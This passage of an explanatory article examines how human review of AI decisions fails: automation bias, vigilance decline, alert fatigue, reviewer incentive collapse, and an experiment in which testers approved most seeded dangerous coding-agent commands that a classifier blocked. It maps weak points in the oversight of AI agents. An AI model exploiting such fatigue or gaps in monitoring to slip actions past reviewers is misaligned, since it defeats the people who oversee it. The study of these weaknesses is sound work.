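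Statistical methods can also control errors for several groups at once. Angelopoulos applies the 2026 method to predictions of reoffending, aiming to reduce bias across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

### Learning to defer

A threshold considers only how likely the AI is to be right, and assumes that reviewers are equally good at every case within a task type. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training a rule on both parties' answers. Let r be 1 if the system passes a case to a person and 0 if the AI decides. The loss on the case is then

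(1 − r) × (1 if the AI is wrong) + r × (1 if the person is wrong)

The loss counts the mistakes of whoever decides, whether that is the AI or the person. The best rule under this loss is to defer to the person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that case.

Madras and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018. They showed that accounting for a person's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness over a rule that ignores who receives the case, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). The approach was still difficult to train because its loss jumps between 0 and 1, and the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly.

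In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute loss that leads to the same best rule. They added "defer" to the list of possible answers. On each training case, the loss rewards the model for raising the score of the correct answer and, if the person was right on that case, the score of "defer" as well.

Suppose "remove" is the right answer for 70% of comments of a certain kind and "keep" for 30%, and moderators are right on 80% of them. Training pushes the scores for "remove", "keep" and "defer" towards 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their total of 1.8, which gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the highest score, so the comment goes to a moderator. If moderators were right on only 60%, "remove" would have the highest score and the AI would remove the comment itself. The AI's confidence is 0.70 in both cases, so a threshold on confidence alone would treat them the same way.

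This could help with a task like deception detection, where the AI's confidence is uninformative but people and the AI have different strengths. However, it needs many cases that have both a human answer and a known correct answer. Xu and colleagues had only 85 test questions that people alone got right, 28 of them about deception, and a flexible model could easily learn accidental patterns from so few.

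Sorting tasks by simple features may capture much of the benefit. The FACTS Search questions that only people got right needed a single search, while those that only the AI got right required several linked facts. A site could treat these as two task types and give each its own threshold.

A plain threshold is enough when reviewers' accuracy is fairly steady within each task type. In that case, if the loss also includes a penalty for each review, the best deferral rule is the threshold formula itself. A threshold is also the practical choice for a site that has only a few hundred labelled cases or can't retrain its AI. Learning to defer is worth trying when reviewers' accuracy varies with features available to the system and the site has thousands of past human decisions to train on.

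Some decisions can also be divided into parts. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess ten aspects of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They then selected aspects for human assessment based on how much each one affected the final score and how uncertain it remained after the AI's assessment. With 20% to 30% of the human assessments, the method predicted review scores about as well as with all of them. Tan and colleagues treated the human assessments as correct, so the study did not measure reviewers' mistakes.

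### Keeping the threshold up to date

After launch, the site usually has human answers to compare with the AI's only for escalated cases. If it refits its threshold on those alone, it may find that the AI could have handled some of them and so lower the threshold, but it can't detect that the threshold was already too low.

A site can fill this gap with the random sample of automated cases it checks for confident errors. In the running example, auditing 5% of the 700 automated cases adds 35 reviews a day, and the site has 149 audited cases by the fifth day. When the site refits the threshold, it has to count each audited case 20 times, because each one represents 20 automated cases.

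Ordinary reviews are not accurate enough for this audit. Suppose each case has two possible answers, reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and the AI 2%, and their errors are independent. They will then disagree on about 12% of automated cases, mostly because the reviewer is wrong. The site needs a second opinion on each disagreement, or the AI's error rate will appear to be about 12% instead of 2%.

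Frequent retesting also brings back the problem of searching many thresholds. If the true error rate is right at the limit and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, a site that tests every week can expect two or three false passes a year.

Researchers study similar problems as "bandits", in which a learner sees only the result of the option it chose, so it must occasionally try others to learn about them. With a threshold, the random audit is the way to try other options. Mou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Montreuil and others on deferral with this kind of feedback, where both the available experts and their reliability can change.

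Reviewers' accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple images fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed attention checks. These cases don't establish how common such falls are.

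If reviewers' accuracy in the running example fell by 11 points, raising their error rate from 10% to 21%, the best threshold would drop from 0.85 to 0.74, and the AI should take over the 200 cases scored 0.80.

Mou and colleagues propose a system that adjusts to such changes as they happen. One version uses a running memory of earlier cases and whether the person's last checked decision was right. In simulations with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The drift curves for the images came from real annotators, but the experts were simulated, so the system still needs to be tested with people at work.

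The system also learns whether the person was right only when it defers a case, and it keeps using that result until it gets another. If it stops deferring because a radiologist is tired, it gets no evidence that she has recovered after lunch. Sending her an occasional case would supply that evidence, if someone checks her answer soon enough for it to be useful.

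## How seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer's accuracy depends on whether the AI's answer is on the screen, as well as on how tired the reviewer is. A moderator who sees "remove" beside a comment may agree without reading the comment properly, or may reject a correct verdict. Both mistakes are common. On escalated cases, agreeing without proper reading does more damage than rejecting correct verdicts, because the AI is wrong most often on those cases.

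### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

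The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Each student faced 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

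Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or map.

| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
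| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. In these figures, unaided participants did better only on the 12 events where the aid failed, although the abstract of the 1999 article reports simply that they did better. Over all 100 events, students with the aid made five more correct responses. An aid can therefore cause many new errors and still be worth having if it is right often enough.

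### Saved effort, learned trust and diffused responsibility

The simplest explanation is that following the aid saves the work of checking it. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students were in that position because they had to work the joystick constantly. A moderator who reads one comment at a time has fewer distractions, so the simulator figures may overstate the problem for moderators.

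Some reviewers may check a case and still give the aid too much weight. They are hard to tell from reviewers who never looked, because a reviewer may sincerely but wrongly remember having checked. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked airline pilots to explain their decisions in simulated flights, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not appeared.

Trust also grows while a system works well. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In the flight simulator, students who thought that the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text states the opposite, but the table beside it shows that errors correlated negatively with the estimated share of failures.) On average, the students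 underestimated the aid, believing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Warning reviewers that an AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from following its wrong answers.

A third explanation is that people feel less responsible when they share a job with a machine. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In another experiment, with 144 students, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no measurable difference, and neither did training that told students they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as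 many unannounced events.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the feeling may not be the cause, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

These mixed results support Alberdi et al. (2009), who warn that the term "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms and that training does not address all of them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, also treat incorrect advice and missing advice as separate problems. Someone who has learned about automation bias can question an instruction on the screen, but nothing prompts them to do so when the aid gives no advice.

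### Radiologists and invented suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, which was right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Since the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, the result doesn't depend on how good mammography software was at the time. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

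| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy, suggestion right | Accuracy, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong, though five people are too few for a precise estimate. Even radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because those 12 images were harder to rate. The experiment can't rule this out, because every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram and there are no unaided ratings for comparison.

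The middle column shows the opposite error: radiologists at every level of experience rated about one in five mammograms wrongly when the AI had suggested the correct rating. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly. Copying every AI suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones, would have produced 28 correct ratings.

### When people use good advice too little

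The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues also overruled a confident AI too often, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, which is different from distrusting the AI.

Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A fact-checker then finds a web page that suggests it is false. Evidence like this is three times as likely to turn up for a false statement as for a true one, so the odds should fall to 9 to 3, or a 75% chance that the statement is true. If the fact-checker treats the page as 12 times as likely for a false statement, the odds become 9 to 12 and they answer "false", even though they gave the AI's figure full weight. A fact-checker who judges the page correctly but cuts the AI's odds to 2 to 1 ends up with odds of 2 to 3 and gives the same wrong answer.

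Agarwal and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing people's probability estimates with and without the AI's figure. On average, people gave the AI's figure about the right weight but gave too much to what they had found themselves. Telling them that the AI is accurate would therefore have done little, because they needed to know how often their own searches misled them. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from badly combining the AI's figure with their own findings. Earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues cite attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between tasks.

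Medical experts have the same difficulty. In a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and others, the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their average performance. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which summarises a discussion with Moehring, gives two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its assessment as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same information. If a shadow on a scan justifies odds of 3 to 1 for disease, and the radiologist and the AI both reach that figure from it, the combined odds are still 3 to 1. Multiplying the two to get 9 to 1 counts the shadow twice. This double-counting made radiologists' decisions worse when the AI was uncertain, which is when a threshold would send them the case.

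People may also put in less effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* reports an argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues that giving an AI too much authority reduces human motivation, so that drivers, for example, stop checking their mirrors. The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI looked confident, but this barely affected their accuracy. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which reduced effort mattered enough that people made better decisions with a less precise AI.

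### How one habit produces both errors

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that people systematically over-rely on AI, even when their own judgment would be better. This finding and the fact-checking result can both be true of the same person, although they seem to contradict each other.

In the running example, suppose each case has two possible answers, reviewers are right 90% of the time unaided, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Now suppose they see the AI's answer on all 1,000 cases and, when they disagree with it, switch to its answer half the time.

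| | 700 confident cases | 300 uncertain cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and AI disagree | 81 | 94 | 175 |
| AI is right when they disagree | 69 | 22 | 91 |
| Errors if reviewers ignore the AI | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Errors if they give way half the time | 42 | 55 | 97 |
| Errors if they always give way | 14 | 80 | 94 |

When the AI is confident and the reviewer disagrees, the AI is right in 69 of 81 cases, so reviewers who defer to it only half the time rely on it too little. Deferring half the time is over-reliance on the uncertain cases, where the reviewer is right in 72 of 94 disagreements, and it raises their errors from 30 to 55. Reviewers would do best to always defer on the confident cases and never on the uncertain ones, which would leave 44 errors in total. A threshold of 0.85 achieves the same result by letting the AI decide the confident cases and giving people the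 rest without showing them its answer.

The last column also shows how a site can be misled about whether to show reviewers the AI's answers. If it tested this on a random sample of all cases, it would find that seeing the answers slightly reduced reviewers' errors, from 100 to 97. It might then show the answers on escalated cases, where they do harm.

The flight-simulator figures lead to a similar conclusion. Students with the aid did 13 percentage points better than unaided students when it was right and 52 points worse when it failed, so such an aid does more harm than good once it fails on more than about 20% of events. The AI in the running example is wrong on 9% of all cases but on 27% of the escalated ones. The comparison is rough because people would probably trust an aid less if it failed that often.

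An uncertain answer does not necessarily do harm if the reviewer can see that it is uncertain. A probability of 0.52 gives them little reason to favor either answer, but the word "true" looks definite even if the AI was almost guessing.

### What to show with an escalated case

Hiding the AI's answer removes commission errors. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding it had almost no effect on accuracy when the AI had already decided the statements on which its confidence was high. People who decided every statement took only three seconds longer per statement when they couldn't see the AI's probability. AI help may save more time in jobs where the AI does more of the work, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan.

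A second option is to show the answer after the reviewer makes a first judgment, as the alerts in the German PRAIM study did. Those alerts helped radiologists find cancers they would have missed, but they applied only to the examinations the software rated most suspicious, where the AI was confident. On the 300 uncertain cases in the running example, reviewers would have to look again at the 94 where they disagreed with the AI. At a minute each, that would add more than an hour and a half of work. The second look could correct at most 22 errors and could turn up to 72 right answers into wrong ones. To avoid adding errors overall, reviewers would have to be more than three times as likely to change their minds when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

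Software could instead collect the reviewer's own probability and combine it with the AI's by formula, which avoids the reviewer's errors in weighing the two. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would barely improve the accuracy of their best split of cases between AI and people.

Showing the confidence score gives the reviewer only one extra number to read. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author of the mammography experiment, suggests it as a safeguard in the RSNA release, although his experiment didn't test it. In fact-checking, a rough score with three levels worked as well as an exact probability. The score has to be calibrated, because an overconfident one makes a wrong answer seem more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong, which found that a bare recommendation can sometimes work better than a probability when the AI already has all the information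 people have. But in that situation the AI should decide the cases itself, since people have nothing to add.

Reviewers who see two candidate answers can tell that the question is open. In a test by Xu and colleagues, this raised people's accuracy on difficult questions only to the AI's own level. It also gives reviewers two explanations to read. The method suits questions with many possible answers, but a moderator choosing between "keep" and "remove" learns nothing from seeing both.

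For escalated cases with two possible answers, hiding the AI's answer is a sensible default, and showing a calibrated score is the best-supported alternative. A site can compare the two by randomly assigning escalated cases to each display. It should not rely on a test that includes cases where the AI was confident.

### Why careful checking costs more as the AI improves

A better display won't help a reviewer who has little reason to look closely. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that reviewers have less reason to do so as AI improves. When errors are rare, checking seldom finds one, so an employer has to pay more to keep people checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might then limit its use of AI, skip human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Bastani and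 Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer sees the AI's answer and chooses effort e, from 0 to 1, which the employer can't observe. The reviewer catches an AI error with probability q(e) and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Effort places a burden c(e) on the reviewer, and each further unit adds at least as much burden as the last. The reviewer knows p and cares only about pay and effort. Pay depends only on whether the final answers are right.

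If the employer pays R for each right answer, the reviewer's expected gain on a case is

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − c(e)

A little more effort raises expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and costs c′(e), where the prime marks the rate of change. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two are equal. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple version in which q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so R = e/p. For reviewers to catch 80% of the AI's errors, the payment must be 8 when the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and 80 when it is wrong on 1%. In both cases, the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32.

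Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate rules, including bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, still require payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero. Their lower bound on these payments, however, grows much more slowly than 1/p.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to reward reviewers for their performance on seeded test cases, where the employer has deliberately made the AI's answer wrong. If a share s of the cases are tests and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one they get right, the illustration gives e = s × b. With 10% tests and a bonus of 8, reviewers again catch 80% of errors, at an average cost of 0.64 a case, however accurate the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't recognise a test without doing the check. The remedy was tested on real survey and protein data, but with simulated people.

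The model's assumptions limit what it can predict. Some reviewers check cases carefully because of professional pride or fear of liability, and an employer can observe some effort, such as how long a case stays open. The mammography experiment suggests that reviewers also turn right answers into wrong ones. A reviewer who can see the AI's answer can rely on its accuracy without making an effort. If the answer is hidden, a lazy reviewer has to guess, and will often be wrong even when the AI is excellent.

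A confidence threshold also weakens the paradox, because p is the AI's error rate on the cases that reviewers see, not on all cases. By the same formula, reviewers who check all 1,000 cases in the running example need a payment of 8.5 for each right answer to catch 80% of the errors, while reviewers who see only the 300 escalated cases need 3. As the AI improves, it escalates fewer cases. If its scores stay calibrated and the threshold stays at 0.85, each escalated case still has more than a 15% chance of being wrong, so the payment stays below 5.4 no matter how good the AI becomes. This limit doesn't apply when a coding agent has to ask permission before every command of a certain type. As the agent improves, the developer approves more good commands for each bad one and has less reason to read them.

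## How the number of escalations wears down scrutiny

Even reviewers with good reason to look closely can struggle to do so as escalated cases accumulate. They work longer, see more requests that look alike and usually find a real problem in a smaller share of them. The running example shows the longer working time and the smaller share of real problems, assuming each review takes a minute.

| Threshold | Cases sent to people | Total reviewing time | Share the AI got wrong |
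|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 40% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 5 hours | 27% |
| Above every score | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 9% |

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors at the higher thresholds, the cause could be time on task, repetition, the rarity of real problems or overload. Breaks and varied prompts may restore attention, but they don't make real problems more common in the queue.

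### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of the pointer. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the alertness of tank crews. In many later experiments, detection stopped falling within 35 minutes.

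Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on how vigilance declines over time. Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A reviewer who catches fewer bad cases may have become worse at telling good from bad (a loss of sensitivity) or may have started to demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything (a stricter criterion). Suppose a fresh reviewer rejects 80 of 100 bad cases and mistakenly rejects 20 of 100 good ones. If three hours later they reject 60 bad cases and 8 good ones, then under signal detection theory the whole change comes from a stricter criterion. If they reject 60 bad cases and still reject 20 good ones, their sensitivity has fallen.

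Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch adopt a stricter criterion or lose sensitivity. Most studies in the 1960s and 1970s found a stricter criterion, but a 1995 meta-analysis found reduced sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. More recent critics reply that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it doesn't justify concluding that sensitivity never declines.

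Some of the decline in detection over a long watch may come from people learning that real problems are rare, rather than from tiredness. People tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and respond less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this explanation.

The vigilance findings also apply better to a developer who watches an agent's commands scroll past, ready to stop it, than to one who has to click "approve" each time. Mackworth's signals were brief, so a lapse of attention meant a miss, and the developer watching the commands is in much the same position as the radar operators. A permission request stays on the screen until the developer answers it, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view. Tiredness alone is therefore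 a weaker explanation for mistakes in answering these requests.

### Repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effect of workload from that of repeated alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres around New York. The clinicians' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

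Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. By the second estimate, a clinician with 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than an otherwise similar clinician with 17%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to the share of reminders they accepted.

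Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians lost interest in new reminders over time. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one of six reminders. That one was for flu vaccination in older patients, probably because more of them had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, their results suggest that repetition does harm mainly by filling the screen with requests that contain no new information.

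If overridden reminders are more likely to come back, clinicians who accept few reminders will see more repeats, which may explain part of the link between repeats and low acceptance. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. The study did not judge which overrides were mistakes, and many may have been sensible.

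Clinicians with alert fatigue reject the software's advice and developers with approval fatigue accept the agent's commands, but both groups give the answer that lets them get back to work. Automation bias can't explain the clinicians' behavior, because it would have made them accept more of the advice.

Recent hospital research also links frequent alerts to poorer responses, though much of the evidence is weak. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerting. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff avoided the alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. That study relied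 partly on the nurses' reports, and busier wards may differ in ways besides the number of alerts.

The timing of escalations matters as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A permission request in the middle of a programming task interrupts the developer in the same way.

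### Rare problems

People can miss a rare problem even when it stays in front of them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, with screening, where experts examine an image for as long as they choose. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that rarity greatly reduces accuracy in such searches. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when half did.

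Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested mammography specialists during real screening work, where cancer is rare. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the test set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013). When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The special session differed from clinical work in other ways, but the result is still good evidence that rarity itself increases misses.

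One explanation in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" come to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Rarity may therefore lead to misses by causing attention to drift.

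The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and others later tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

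A confidence threshold partly offsets the rarity of errors because it sends people the cases the AI is more likely to have got wrong. But a particular type of error can still be rare when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Moderators who reject a quarter of the AI's verdicts, mostly because it misread sarcasm, could still miss the one threat of violence they see in a month.

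### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests people and software on the same permission requests. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks its commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

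Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

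| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and a person had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of the 937 the classifier stopped alone, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. To block those six more, the site would have to keep asking people about every command the classifier allows, and nearly all of those are presumably safe.

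The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, where their review could have helped most. They blocked 5.2% of these 116 commands, compared with 14.6% of those the classifier also blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Reviewers in the running example were similarly unhelpful when most of their errors were on cases that were hard for the AI.

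The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But session length can't explain most of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved 874.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

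Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the classifier scoring well. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. It designed the classifier to block destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up mostly of such commands would favor the classifier.

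The testers were also not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Developers with months of work on the same computer would probably block more than 17% at the start. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

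The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate, because some testers may have gone through more prompts than others. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned session lengths or the position of the dangerous command. Suppose half the testers read every command and block 29% of the dangerous ones, while the other half click through quickly and block 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the fast group gets past 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% even though no tester has become less careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts.

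The comparison does not include how often the classifier blocks safe commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands, but it would have been useless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that blocks 1% of safe commands will wrongly block about ten for every dangerous command issued. The closest figure in the announcement is that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful but does not report how many of the blocks were correct.

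The same gap affects the testers' results. *Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate alone can't separate attention from response bias. If testers also stopped rejecting safe commands, they had become more reluctant to reject anything, but if they kept rejecting them at the same rate, they had become worse at recognising danger. Counting the safe commands they rejected at each stage would help to show which happened.

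Despite these problems, the classifier would probably still have beaten people on clearly dangerous commands, since the gap is 75 percentage points. But the problems do limit how far the results apply to other sites. A site's own reviewers may not catch 17% of errors when fresh and 5% when tired, particularly if they are specialists deciding uncertain cases.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company suggests that many users approve the prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully.

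However, careful users of a good agent would approve nearly every prompt too. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature or a simpler design. Plans and permission prompts differ in how often they appear, how much the user has to read and how often there is a good reason to reject them, so the two rates can't show how much of the difference comes from volume.

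Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Hospital staff who disabled alarms did much the same. The 97% rate is also an average for only the prompts that users still see, so it leaves out commands from people who had already stopped the prompts.

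Another comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The data come from real work, but users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged the two kinds of session at different rates, the percentages would not reflect the risk in ordinary use.

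### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed reviewers over a much longer period. They studied pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. The sample contains 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests. The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

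| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22%. The table compares the earliest and latest parts of each person's experience, so it shows the change at its largest. Approval rose less between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over half of reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

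Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Among 728 people who reviewed both kinds of code in the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written code rose. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research that extended use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. The fall in approval of human-written code counts against this, because reviewers who had lost the ability to find faults should have approved more of it.

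Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. In their view, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

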